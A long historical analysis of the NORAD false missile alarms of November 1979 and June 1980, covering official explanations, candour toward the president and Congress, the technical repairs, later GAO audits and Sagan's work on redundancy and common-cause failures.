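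The rocket body was a natural explanation because a few weeks earlier, as Odom had mentioned in his memorandum on the Oregon call, PARCS had reported a track with "high confidence" that turned out to be a falling space object. Investigators may have found better evidence about Oregon in the following year, but neither published report gives any. In one passage, GAO's auditors attributed the March 1980 alarm to the Oregon radar, apparently by mistake, since their own list puts that radar in the October alarm. Nobody had an obvious motive for these slips, which are what one would expect when people write short summaries from other short summaries.

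### The wrong tape

After the alarm of 9 November 1979, newspapers reported that a NORAD staff member had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion and says it came from Pentagon briefings. The false attack came from software that NORAD was using to test its 427M computers, and nobody could explain how the data had reached the live display.

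NORAD's own investigation did not find the cause either. A review board, like those that investigate aircraft accidents, spent four months on the case and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. On 14 March, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the way a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. Hartinger did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, but he wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

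When the cause of a failure is unknown, a safeguard has to work whatever the cause was. Testing on a computer with no connection to the live system would do that, and Hartinger listed a separate test facility among the major tasks still to be done. Brown had much weaker grounds when he told Carter in November, in a memorandum that Odom forwarded, that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". His reason was that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The review board still had almost three months of testing ahead of it.

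Brown's rule would stop a careless connection, but a fault could still pass test data to the live displays during an approved test. Officers who knew about the test would be less likely to believe the data. Test data passed as real data twice in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

The papers that then reached the president left out the doubt about the cause. The fact sheet of 5 June 1980 attributed the November alarm to "an inadvertent injection of a test scenario" and added that extensive corrective action had followed. In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, Brown said that the new alarms, unlike the November one, could not be traced to improper test procedures. Hartinger's staff had briefed Pentagon officials in January, so people in the department knew that the investigation was less conclusive than this suggested. Brown's reference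 to improper test procedures is still defensible, because running such tests on live equipment was itself poor procedure.

Senator Hart visited NORAD in Colorado after the November alarm and asked why it had allowed testing on its live warning computer. A NORAD message of 20 December 1979, which the National Security Archive summarizes, describes his briefing. The officers told him that NORAD had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. They also told the Pentagon that they had avoided discussing the link between the 427M and the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, the military's standard family of command computers. GAO had criticized this link in 1978. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had required NORAD to use the standard machines over its protests, and the machines had too little capacity for its work.

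If investigators attribute the false alarm to one person and a tape, the remedy is retraining, a warning notice or a stricter rule. If they also ask why tests were running on the live computers, they find a refused budget request and an equipment policy set by the Joint Chiefs. The remedies are then more expensive, and the people who have to approve them may be the ones who made the earlier decisions. In his memorandum to Carter, Brown mentioned unspecified "bugs" in the 427M, but not the refused request or the policy.

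The tape story has persisted. Gates repeated it in his 1996 memoirs, UPI (2019) described the alarm as "a nearly catastrophic blunder" at NORAD, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* attributes the alarm to a "war game" tape.

### The 46-cent chip

The official explanation of the June alarms changed several times. The fullest version is in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), which Brown gave Carter in August 1980. GAO officials gave a congressional committee one of the shortest versions in 1985.

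| Date | Source | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 1980 | Fact sheet for Carter | not yet known |
| 7 June | Brown to Carter | a malfunctioning minicomputer |
| 14 June | Assistant secretary to Brown | probably one integrated circuit |
| 18 June | *New York Times* headline | a 46-cent item |
| 12 July | Brown to Carter | the suspected circuit, which would not fail again in tests |
| August | Brown to Carter | a failed circuit board, weak error checks, and no monitor on outgoing data |
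| October | Hart and Goldwater | a faulty integrated circuit |
| May 1981 | GAO | procedural errors and weak software checks, for 1979 and 1980 together |
| 1985 | GAO testimony | a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, for 1979 and 1980 together |

Gerald Dinneen, the assistant secretary responsible for communications and command systems, told Brown that his investigators were not completely certain about the circuit. A few days later, he briefed the press on the failed 46-cent chip. When Carter read in July that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again, he put an exclamation mark in the margin.

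Engineers still had good reason to suspect the chip. NORAD had run its computers in the configuration of 3 June, and the false numbers had returned on 6 June, which showed that the fault lay somewhere in that equipment. A chip that fails only now and then can easily pass when tested by itself. Engineers had also noticed silver tarnish on the chip's pins. Hart and Goldwater list four organizations that examined it, including the chip's maker, Texas Instruments, and a laboratory at the Air Force Academy, and all four concluded that tarnish had not contributed.

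One of the four, Ford Aerospace, went further and named the chip as the cause of the June alarms. GAO's audit shows that the company had been a software contractor for NORAD's communications segment, so it had some interest in finding a fault in the hardware. But Brown reported that an independent team of computer experts was almost convinced that the chip was the cause, so Ford's interest is not enough to discredit the finding.

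In August, Brown wrote that the physical cause of the chip's failure was still unknown, and he no longer treated the chip as the whole explanation. Simple error checks existed, but the computers removed and restored them as a message passed between parts of the system. The NORAD crew had no monitor on their outgoing data and had wrongly assumed that the other posts saw what they saw. Brown told Carter that if the department had corrected any one of the three faults before 3 June, it would have prevented the false alerts or ended them sooner.

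On that reasoning, the chip is no more to blame than the missing monitor. Replacing it was also the least useful of the three repairs, because it would fix only one of the 427M's 552 circuit boards, which were broadly similar in design and built to commercial rather than military standards. Better error checks would help against a failure in any of them. Brown warned that if the 427M were running again that day and the same fault returned, false messages would very probably go out again.

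Even his list left out the line-test message, which had the format of an attack warning. If NORAD had tested its lines with a message that had no field for missiles, the same random errors would have garbled the test without putting missiles on the screen. The Pentagon knew this, because it cited both "faulty message design" and the chip when it explained the June alarms, according to the National Security Archive.

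The popular explanation for the failure was "a 46-cent chip", perhaps because the price makes a good story. The computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) gave a more careful account. He identified the part as a 74175 circuit and located it between the computers that analysed the sensor data and the lines to the other command posts.

### What Brown told the president

Brown was more candid in his memorandum on the November alarm than its best-known lines suggest. He told Carter that the incident "causes me real concern", that it had revealed mistakes, and that the department had considerable work to do on strategic command and control. But he thought a "higher order of concern" was whether people kept control of the warning system and the nuclear forces, and he found the events reassuring on this point.

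Each person who passed the memorandum on made it shorter and more comforting. Odom told Brzezinski that Brown added very little to what they had already sent the president, who should see the longer version "if only for the record". In the covering note prepared for Carter, Brzezinski wrote that Brown had concluded that the system "has been vindicated", since it had contained and corrected the errors. He left out the concern and the unfinished work. Carter did have the full text, and he wrote on it his complaint about hearing of the alarm late.

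Brown also suggested stressing, if Congress, the press or the allies asked, that the incident had been "completely contained within the command and control community". But ten fighters had taken off, and Brown had mentioned them earlier in the same memorandum. He presumably meant that no nuclear forces had reacted, but a listener would have taken it to mean that nothing outside the command posts had moved.

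By 7 June 1980 he was much more worried. He called the situation "very serious" and wrote that the new alarms "weaken further" his confidence in the computer system. The word "further" implies that the November alarm had already shaken it, though this is hard to see in the November memorandum. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real one. He told Carter that the department would be "brutally honest internally" and would make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity".

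Six days later, Brown sent Carter material for answering questions about the alarms, in which he predicted that the human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action. He also wrote that the right people had recognized the false warning within two or three minutes. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon may well have doubted the warning that early, but on 3 June NORAD took about 15 minutes to judge the data false. Borning wrote in 1987 that the alert had been cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds, so an account in which the event was brief was still circulating among specialists seven years later.

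The two June papers do not contradict each other outright, because Brown consistently distinguished the computers, which he expected to fail occasionally, from the people, whom he trusted to notice. In July he warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. But he never supported the claim of "no chance". He could point to a handful of alarms, all in peacetime, that officers had judged correctly while working sensors showed nothing. Sagan gives a harder case, a false alarm that coincides with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

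### Congress, the press and foreign governments

Congress received less information than the president did. After the alarm of 3 June, Graham Claytor, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to the chairmen of the two armed services committees. In his memorandum *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski told Carter that Claytor had kept the letter brief so that it could serve as a press release "if the incident leaks". Claytor reported the false data, the engine starts and the take-off of an aircraft in the Pacific. He omitted that the president's own command post had taxied out for an emergency launch, which the fact sheet for Carter included. Brzezinski also told Carter that the Defense Department did not yet know what had triggered the display, and that the "mysteries" of this and other recent incidents had disturbed the department enough to order a major review.

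The press understated some things and overstated others. After the November alarm, sources told the *New York Times* that the warning had been "deemed insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials". The National Security Archive regards this as misleading because it places the night-time call to Brzezinski during that alarm. The call may have come in June 1980 instead, but even if it did, the Pentagon had convened a conference meant for senior officers in November. The *Times* also carried the doubtful report of a low-level alert at missile bases, which officials trying to calm the public are unlikely to have invented.

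The claim that nobody had told the leaders caused trouble abroad. On 14 November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a private message calling the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". He cited reports that neither the president nor the secretary of defense had heard about it at the time. He was right about Carter, as Carter's own complaint shows. That winter, Senator Hart asked NORAD whether the two men had been told.

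Officials in Washington disagreed about how to answer Brezhnev's message. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. He feared that Moscow might build public support for "a major investigation" and disrupt NATO's decision, due in December, on new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no need to reply, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin.

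Shulman was also one of the few officials to raise the underlying problem. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance on 16 November, he wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he saw a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Someone drew a line through the text, and it is unclear whether Vance received the memorandum. On 4 December, the United States sent the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman considered the reply gratuitously insulting. The Soviets answered that they had acted out of "profound and natural concern".

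The allies were told a more accurate story about the cause than newspaper readers were.

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, sent to NATO on 28 November, attributed the alarm to test data sent out by mistake, not to an operator. It also said that fighters had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time". Sagan pointed out that there had been no earlier alert. But the telegram's preceding sentence gives the moment when all commands had rejected the data, so "that time" may mean that moment. If so, the statement is true but evasive, because it avoids saying that the false warning itself caused the fighters to take off.

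Moscow also exaggerated. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, the Soviet news agency TASS said that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, according to The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing one. GAO's auditors thought that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", a smaller and more plausible claim. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, an unnamed official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

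### Concealment, error or self-defence

Officials deliberately withheld some of the information. Brown wanted little publicity, and Claytor drafted a press release to use only if the story leaked. There were respectable reasons for this secrecy. A full account of the June alarms would have revealed to the Soviet Union which lines carried unchecked data and how SAC responded to them, and Brown worried that repeated failures would weaken Soviet belief in the American deterrent. By 2012 the Defense Department had released a censored copy of Dinneen's 14 June 1980 report to Brown. The version that an appeals panel declassified in January 2025 still lacks the passage on what commands should do when a warning appears.

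Carter was entitled to know everything, so security cannot explain the simplifications in papers written for him. Haste explains some of them. Brown wrote his November memorandum less than two weeks after the alarm, when an accidental transfer of test data was the best explanation available, but he was wrong to say the failure could not happen again before the investigators had finished. Haste does not excuse the later papers, which repeated the same simple explanation after the review board had failed to confirm it.

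Ordinary bureaucratic defensiveness explains most of what remains. Officials said their own staff had performed well, chose the most favourable time for recognizing an error, and left out budget decisions that would have embarrassed colleagues. They did not need to coordinate to do this, and there is no sign that they did. A coordinated cover-up would not have produced Brown's August memorandum, in which he told the president that the error checks had been "totally inadequate" and that the same fault would probably cause false warnings again.

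The November 1979 papers fit Sagan's reading well, including his claim that officials persuaded themselves the system was foolproof, but the 1980 evidence fits less well. That year Brown blamed the design, brought in outside experts and passed on their view that nobody could make so large a system completely failure-proof. Hart and Goldwater also wrote that there was no guarantee against future false alerts. By August, the people who could order repairs had a reasonably full explanation of the June alarms, but a much poorer one of the November alarm.

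## The repairs, what they prevented and what they missed

The repairs closely followed the official explanations. Since nobody had found the cause of the November alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility. After June, NORAD changed the messages it sent to the other command posts and how it checked them, and SAC changed the rule that had sent its crews to their bombers.

| Repair | Failure it answered | Progress |
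|---|---|---|
| Separate test facility | Test data reached the live displays in November 1979 | Partly in use from 29 September 1980, full use due in March 1981 |
| Error checks on outgoing messages | Equipment altered messages without anyone noticing | Complete by October 1980 |
| Display of outgoing messages at NORAD | NORAD could not see what it was sending | Complete by October 1980 |
| New format for the line-check message | A corrupted line check looked like an attack | In use by May 1981, possibly earlier |
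| SAC compares NORAD's data with direct sensor data | Crews reacted to any warning at all | In force by July 1980, as an interim measure |

The dates come from Hart and Goldwater, from GAO's audit of 1981 and from Budura's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*.

### A separate computer for tests

The new facility stood in Colorado Springs, outside the mountain, with no electrical connection to the live system. According to GAO, it could do the same work as the 427M. NORAD leased the computers from Honeywell and bought some of the other equipment from Ford Aerospace. The facility cost $16 million. Programmers could test new software there, and deliberately overload it, without risk to the live displays.

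This changed the design, because software testing and live warning no longer shared a machine. The alarm also shifted priorities. NORAD's earlier request for such a computer had failed, but Hart and Goldwater report that after the alarm, the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

### What NORAD sent to the other posts

In June 1980 the faulty equipment turned zeros into twos after NORAD's computers had finished analysing the data. In the common character codes of the time, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one wrong bit was enough. A simple parity check can catch that. It adds one bit to each character, for example to make the number of ones even, so that a single wrong bit makes the number odd.

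The 427M had checks of this kind, but its computers removed and replaced them as a message moved from stage to stage. If a number changed while the message had no check attached, the next stage calculated a valid check for the wrong number.

NORAD therefore added a check that covered each message from end to end, with help from the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. In this cyclic redundancy check, the sending computer treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division, and if the message has changed on the way, the remainders will almost certainly differ. This protected against a failure in any of the boards along the route, so it was a much broader repair than a new chip. But the check could only show that a message had arrived unchanged, so it would have passed the false attack of November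 1979.

The new display at NORAD showed its crew what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded whenever a message reporting missiles went out. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warning messages, whereas in November 1979 the computers had forwarded the warning automatically. Releasing messages by hand would almost certainly have delayed them somewhat in a real attack, though the other posts would still have had their direct satellite and PAVE PAWS data.

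Changing the line-check message was probably the cheapest repair and one of the best. NORAD replaced the blank attack warnings it had been sending with a standard communications test, which had no missile count that an error could fill in.

### SAC's comparison rule

Hart and Goldwater write that SAC's new rule required the duty officer, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the data he received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. In Budura's more specific account, SAC would not raise its readiness until either NORAD had expressed enough confidence in the warning or direct data had come in from the satellites or PAVE PAWS.

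Under this rule, the crews would have stayed in their quarters on 3 and 6 June, since the direct lines showed nothing on either day. The false BMEWS reports would not have changed this, because the satellites should have detected any launches.

This repair is the best evidence of learning in the record. In mid-June, Brown was still telling Carter that SAC had to act on any warning, however unlikely. Five weeks later, Budura listed the new rule among the measures taken. The organization had changed an assumption that its leaders had just defended, which is close to what Argyris and Schön meant by double-loop learning. Nobody admitted that the old rule had been wrong. Hart and Goldwater called the engine starts "a prudent step" and thought it right to start the engines very early, yet they counted the new rule among the most significant repairs. These two views are compatible if checking a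 second screen takes only a few seconds.

According to Perrow's theory, a repair lowers the risk of an accident if it makes the system simpler or gives its operators more time. The test facility and the new line check each removed a connection through which false data could reach a warning display. SAC's rule added a pause between a number appearing on a screen and crews running to their aircraft, and having NORAD's commander release messages added another pause earlier in the chain. The error checks, the extra display and the alarm added equipment to catch mistakes that the rest of the system might still make, but they didn't directly simplify the system or give operators more time.

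### The case that the organizations learned

The search for faults went well beyond the chip. Hart and Goldwater list eight completed engineering studies and two still in progress. Honeywell checked all its equipment in the 427M. Air Force engineers traced more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation. Another group found problems in the power supplies of the communications equipment and had them rewired. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was studying how the displays and procedures might mislead their users, and the contractor Teledyne Brown was examining how pieces of software passed data to one another.

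Some of the learning happened within days. After the alarm of 3 June, according to the National Security Archive, the command posts set up a continuously open telephone conference. On 6 June, NORAD rejected the warning within about four minutes, compared with about 15 on 3 June. According to the White House memorandum written that evening, the president's airborne command post did not move, though it had taxied into position on 3 June. Officers who had seen the same false data earlier in the week would have recognized it faster anyway, but the open line must have helped them compare screens.

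NORAD launched no fighters in June, but this is weak evidence because its own screens were clear. Later events support the case more strongly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear alert practices, wrote that the warning system continued to fail after 1980 but that these failures did not trigger alert measures. This is what one would expect if SAC's new rule was working. The National Security Archive, which repeats Blair's claim from a newspaper article, gives no dates or numbers. Still, Blair had no reason to overstate how well the system worked, since he believed that adopting plans to launch missiles while under attack had weakened its safeguards.

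Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognized that the data were false and prevented any irrevocable step. They also thought the Defense Department's technical measures appeared appropriate.

By that standard, though, any false alarm that does not end in a launch counts as a success, and the senators had doubts too. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the data were false. Staff had been good at recognizing errors, but the senators asked whether they could have recognized a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the stray data. They also asked whether any checklist could cover every situation, and whether training taught controllers the right balance between following the list and using their judgement. The senators did not answer these questions, and none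 of the five main repairs dealt with them.

### Test data on live lines

Operators had mistaken test data for an attack at least once before the November alarm. The National Security Archive mentions false warnings at NORAD during the Cuban missile crisis that remained almost unknown for many years, and Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes one of them. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, near Tampa. They had been running a tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and confused the two. NORAD learned of the mistake after the predicted impact time had passed without an explosion.

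If NORAD made a rule about simulations after that episode, it did not prevent the 1979 alarm. After that alarm, Brown relied, in the memorandum that Odom forwarded, on a rule that everyone concerned must be warned before anyone connected the test computer. Test data still passed for real data on 5 March 1980, less than four months later, and again the next day.

The memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff file describe both events. On 5 March, engineers were testing the new, not yet operational PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast while a general at NORAD watched. Two simulations went well, but during another, the radar's computer matched a simulated target with one it classified as real and reported it to NORAD. A minute after the tape started, NORAD opened a missile display conference.

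The test on 6 March involved a warning satellite, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The organizers took every precaution that Brown's rule required, and more. They told all users 72 hours ahead, switched on lights at NORAD to show that a test was running, and opened a voice line to everyone. But an operator at the satellite's ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the test data went out as real. The Joint Staff blamed the operator in a draft memorandum. William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wrote that the mistake had occurred at Buckley, in Colorado, where staff had ordered the wrong setting.

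The rule failed to keep test data off the live lines on 6 March, but it kept the consequences small because everyone on the voice line knew at once what had happened. No forces reacted on either day. Perry was reassured by this and wrote that the test procedures ruled out any false alert. He must have meant an alert of the forces, since false data had just reached the command posts twice. He also sent Dinneen, his colleague in charge of command systems, to NORAD the next day to recommend further action.

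Each event led to a narrow repair, a software change for the radar and a new procedure for the switch. The $16 million facility probably would not have prevented either event. It duplicated the computers in the mountain, but these errors began in a radar's own computer and at a satellite ground station. Testing whether sensors, lines and command posts work together requires real sensors and real lines. GAO reasonably wrote in 1981 that the November type of false alert should not recur, now that NORAD had stopped testing on the live 427M. But neither GAO nor Hart and Goldwater, in their public assessments of that repair, mentioned the two March errors that showed its limits.

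NORAD tried to catch the June fault by running a test on its live system. On 4 June, it installed what Budura calls a software trap, meant to recognize the error if it came back, and then ran its computers in the configuration that had failed. It had written the trap in a day and had no separate facility to test it. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum that the trap did not identify the twos at once when they returned on 6 June. The trap was also supposed to stop false data from going out, he wrote, and had not done so. The lines to SAC were still open, and SAC's duty officer still had his old instructions.

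NORAD had a good reason to run the risk. A chip that fails only now and then is hard to find, and the second failure allowed engineers to locate it. But NORAD also had a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, and it moved its warning work there after the second alarm. It could perhaps have done this on 4 June and kept the suspect equipment running without anyone receiving its warnings. The backup lacked some displays for judging the details of an attack, which may be why NORAD did not switch sooner.

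### Faults that auditors had already reported

None of the five repairs addressed the problems that GAO had reported in September 1978, fourteen months before the November alarm. According to the 1981 audit's summary of that report, NORAD's standard military computers had so little capacity that NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements. The software that came with the computers was not written to handle data as it arrived, and NORAD was spending nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, to make it do so. NORAD also had to track most of the 4,000 or more objects in space by less accurate methods than it had planned. This matters for false alarms because a radar can mistake a falling object for a missile.

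Management of the 427M was just as poor. Eight contractors worked on it under four Air Force contracting offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, to have the programme office moved from Massachusetts to Colorado. In 1975 the Air Force moved the programme's managers but left the management of contracts where it was. An independent review in 1977 recommended a single contracting manager, but the Massachusetts office rejected the idea. By 1978 the system was $80 to $100 million over budget and more than three years late.

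The electricity supply was unreliable too. If commercial power failed, the computers stopped for five or six minutes until a second source took over, and a submarine-launched missile could arrive in little more time than that.

GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of testimony to Congress, records that nobody took effective action on these findings and that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979. The false attack appeared on the system's screens two months later. GAO did not claim that the wrong computers or the divided management directly caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but an organization that spends a quarter of its software effort making unsuitable machines work has less left for error checks.

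Hart and Goldwater called the divided management of missile warning one of the more disturbing conditions they found. SAC managed the sensors, another Air Force command ran the communications and electronics, and a third developed new equipment. The Aerospace Defense Command, the American part of NORAD, was left with the command post and the job of interpreting the data. The senators traced this to the decline of air defence against bombers during the 1970s, when Congress pressed for smaller headquarters. Missile warning had shared a headquarters with air defence and was broken up along with it, though the need for warning was growing.

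They found no evidence that the division had contributed to the June alarms. They recommended putting the resources under one commander, but wanted to keep the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from the people who respond to it. Everyone they asked agreed with this separation, and they noted that almost nobody had studied it.

Senators Hart and Goldwater blamed the rules for buying computers, which were the same for missile warning as for military payrolls. But GAO found that the 427M and a typical NORAD upgrade both took 34 months to reach a contract. A typical upgrade then needed another 30 months, while the 427M was heading for 121, so the delay had built up after the purchase. This finding was convenient for Representative Jack Brooks, who had requested the audit, because the law on buying computers was known as the Brooks Act. The figures are still fairly convincing,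 at least for the 427M.

GAO was too optimistic. It wrote in 1981 that NORAD was planning the replacement logically and that the work was not urgent enough to justify an exemption from the normal rules. The upgrade was planned to take eight years and took eighteen. Hart and Goldwater had warned that it could take more than twice as long as planned.

### The state of the system in 1985

Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, reviewed the old list of faults for a House subcommittee in September 1985. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), he reported real progress on some of them. In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs had stopped requiring the warning system to use standard computers. An uninterruptible power supply was due for completion in November 1985, seven years after GAO had asked for it. NORAD had also built alternative routes around the 427M, so a breakdown in the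 communications segment could no longer stop the whole system.

Other faults remained. The standard computers were still in use, and parts of them were becoming obsolete and hard to maintain. The 427M's functions were so entangled that its software was very difficult to change. In 1982, the House Committee on Government Operations had recommended sending Congress quarterly progress reports. Defense officials replied that this was "a little much for us to do", and GAO found no evidence that they had sent any.

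The command posts also processed data differently. NORAD used the 427M while the other three posts used another system, and the two systems could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later.

These differences mattered more after the repairs, because SAC's new rule depended on comparing two sets of data. In June 1980, the disagreement between screens had helped officers see that the warning was false. In an actual attack, a disagreement caused only by the software might lead them to doubt a real warning. Bowsher did not draw this connection, but he warned that assessments could differ even when the inputs were identical.

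### A replacement eleven years late

The Air Force's answer to most of these faults was to replace the computers. The expected date kept moving:

| Date of estimate | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 1988 |
| 1982 | fiscal year 1987 |
| 1985 | 1992 at the earliest |
| 1989 | December 1995 |
| 1994 | December 1998 |

The Air Force repeated the mistakes of the 427M when it developed the replacement. It divided the work into five separate programmes and bought computers for them before working out how much data they would have to handle. The office in Massachusetts was again in charge of acquisition. After the 1978 audit, NORAD had taken over all the 427M contracts and hired experienced people to manage them, and GAO had praised it for this. But the change in management did not last, and ten years later several commands were running the new project by consensus, through boards and working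 groups.

In July 1989, GAO reported that nobody below the chief of staff of the Air Force had authority over the whole warning system, and recommended a single manager. In September, GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that critical deficiencies were still unresolved. It asked the Defense Acquisition Board, which approves large projects, to justify any decision to let the work continue before the Air Force had a sound plan for correcting the deficiencies. The board let the work continue, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

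According to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991), the Defense Department had still not appointed a single manager. The Air Force's inspector general had found in 1990 that no organization was responsible for making the parts work together. The Air Force was postponing or relaxing requirements to stay within its budget. On one set of displays, it accepted a delay of around fifteen seconds when switching between critical screens, although the specification allowed only two. Engineers at the MITRE Corporation modelled the new communications segment under nine attacks, and it could not handle the message load in any of them. They then proposed ways to send urgent messages first and set others aside, which made the load manageable in the model.

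*Cheyenne Mountain System Acquisitions*, a study by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Ellis Conoley, found the same pattern in three successive computer programmes at NORAD: unrealistic specifications, overspent budgets, delays and unclear responsibility. Each time, senior commanders had to step in before the system worked. Conoley thought that Granite Sentry, one part of the new project, had shown how to do better. But the Air Force halted its second phase in March 1990 because of serious problems in testing, and the slow displays were also part of Granite Sentry.

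GAO's *Attack Warning* (1992) called the project "an example of how not to build a system". Its five parts had to work as one, yet no overall design described how they should fit together. The Air Force could have drawn one up in 1989, when it merged the programmes, but did not because, an official told GAO, the resulting changes would have been too expensive and taken too long. Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in power plants, where managers avoided deep causes they could not fix quickly.

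GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994) reports that in testing, the new communications segment often took too long to pass on critical warnings and sometimes failed to pass them on at all. The Air Force had to keep the old computers running beside the new ones, at an extra $22 million a year. One fault weakened the protection against false alarms. When two sensors detect the same threat, each sends a message, and the second gives officers more confidence in the first. In some circumstances, the new software could mistake the second message for a duplicate and discard it.

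The Air Force had begun to reorganize the project in 1993. It grouped the work by mission, so that it would develop all the parts needed for missile warning together, and it made one director responsible from development through maintenance. GAO welcomed both changes. They came thirteen years after Hart and Goldwater asked for unified management, and they applied only to this project.

The Air Force declared the replacement operational in 1998, eleven years late and almost $1 billion over budget, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). That year, the Defense Department found that some of the replacement's systems were poorly integrated and that manufacturers had stopped making some of its components. A successor programme began in 2000. By 2006 its expected cost had risen by about half, to $707 million, and it had no completion date. So even after the replacement took over, the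 Air Force never had the integrated system that GAO had been asking for since 1978.

### False warnings after 1980

Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the failures of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped" and NORAD was still working on the problem. He gave no number to compare with NORAD's 1980 estimate of two or three computer errors a year, so his testimony doesn't show whether errors had become rarer. GAO's later audits deal mainly with costs, delays and technical faults. In 2012 the National Security Archive was still waiting for decisions on its requests to declassify more documents about false warnings.

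Bowsher's statement is consistent with Blair's. Under SAC's new rule, a false event at NORAD would normally stay inside the command posts unless a sensor or NORAD's own judgement supported it, so the computers could keep making errors that crews, reporters and foreign governments never noticed. The rule made each error less dangerous, but it may also have reduced the pressure to replace the computers, since a public alarm had led to a test facility in less than a year.

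## How added safeguards create new ways to fail

NORAD's repairs after June 1980 included error checks, a display of outgoing messages and an alarm. Organizations usually add such safeguards for redundancy. If several sensors, channels or people do the same job, one can fail without the whole system failing.

Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that redundancy can also make a system more dangerous. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants, and Sagan warned that this might leave the plants less secure. He gave three reasons: backups can fail together, people check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too, and people who feel protected take more risks.

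He had already made a similar claim about nuclear weapons in the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, where he wrote that adding safety devices to such complex organizations "often produces hidden common-mode failures". Simple arithmetic can show how this happens, but we have to look at actual cases to learn whether it happens often.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose two warning channels each fail once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, both fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

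Real channels usually share something, such as a power supply, a program or a maintenance crew. A common-cause failure, which Sagan calls a common-mode error, happens when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. In 1982, a Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta and all four of its engines stopped. Having four engines was good protection against a fault in one of them, but the ash entered them all. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives another example, the hydraulic lines of the DC-10 airliner. Language models trained on similar text may share errors in the same way.

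Let p be the failure rate of each channel and β the share of failures that have a common cause. The rate at which both fail together is then roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures that hit both channels at once, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.01 and a tenth of failures share a cause, the sum is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. The pair fails almost eleven times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures.

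If the shared cause also disables a third channel, adding that channel lowers the failure rate only to 1 in 999. As the NASA report *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* points out, no number of backups can bring the total failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would help more, lowering the rate for two channels to about 1 in 1,700.

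Two channels are still about nine times better than one in this example. A common cause of failure limits the benefit of redundancy, but redundancy does harm only if the added part introduces a new danger.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which Sagan uses jet engines as an example. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode or start a fire that destroys everything. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures are this destructive. The last column of the table applies that figure to a hypothetical engine that fails on one flight in 100, in an aircraft that can fly on a single engine.

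| Number of units | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth share a cause | Aircraft lost, if 40% of engine failures destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 125 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 84 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63 |

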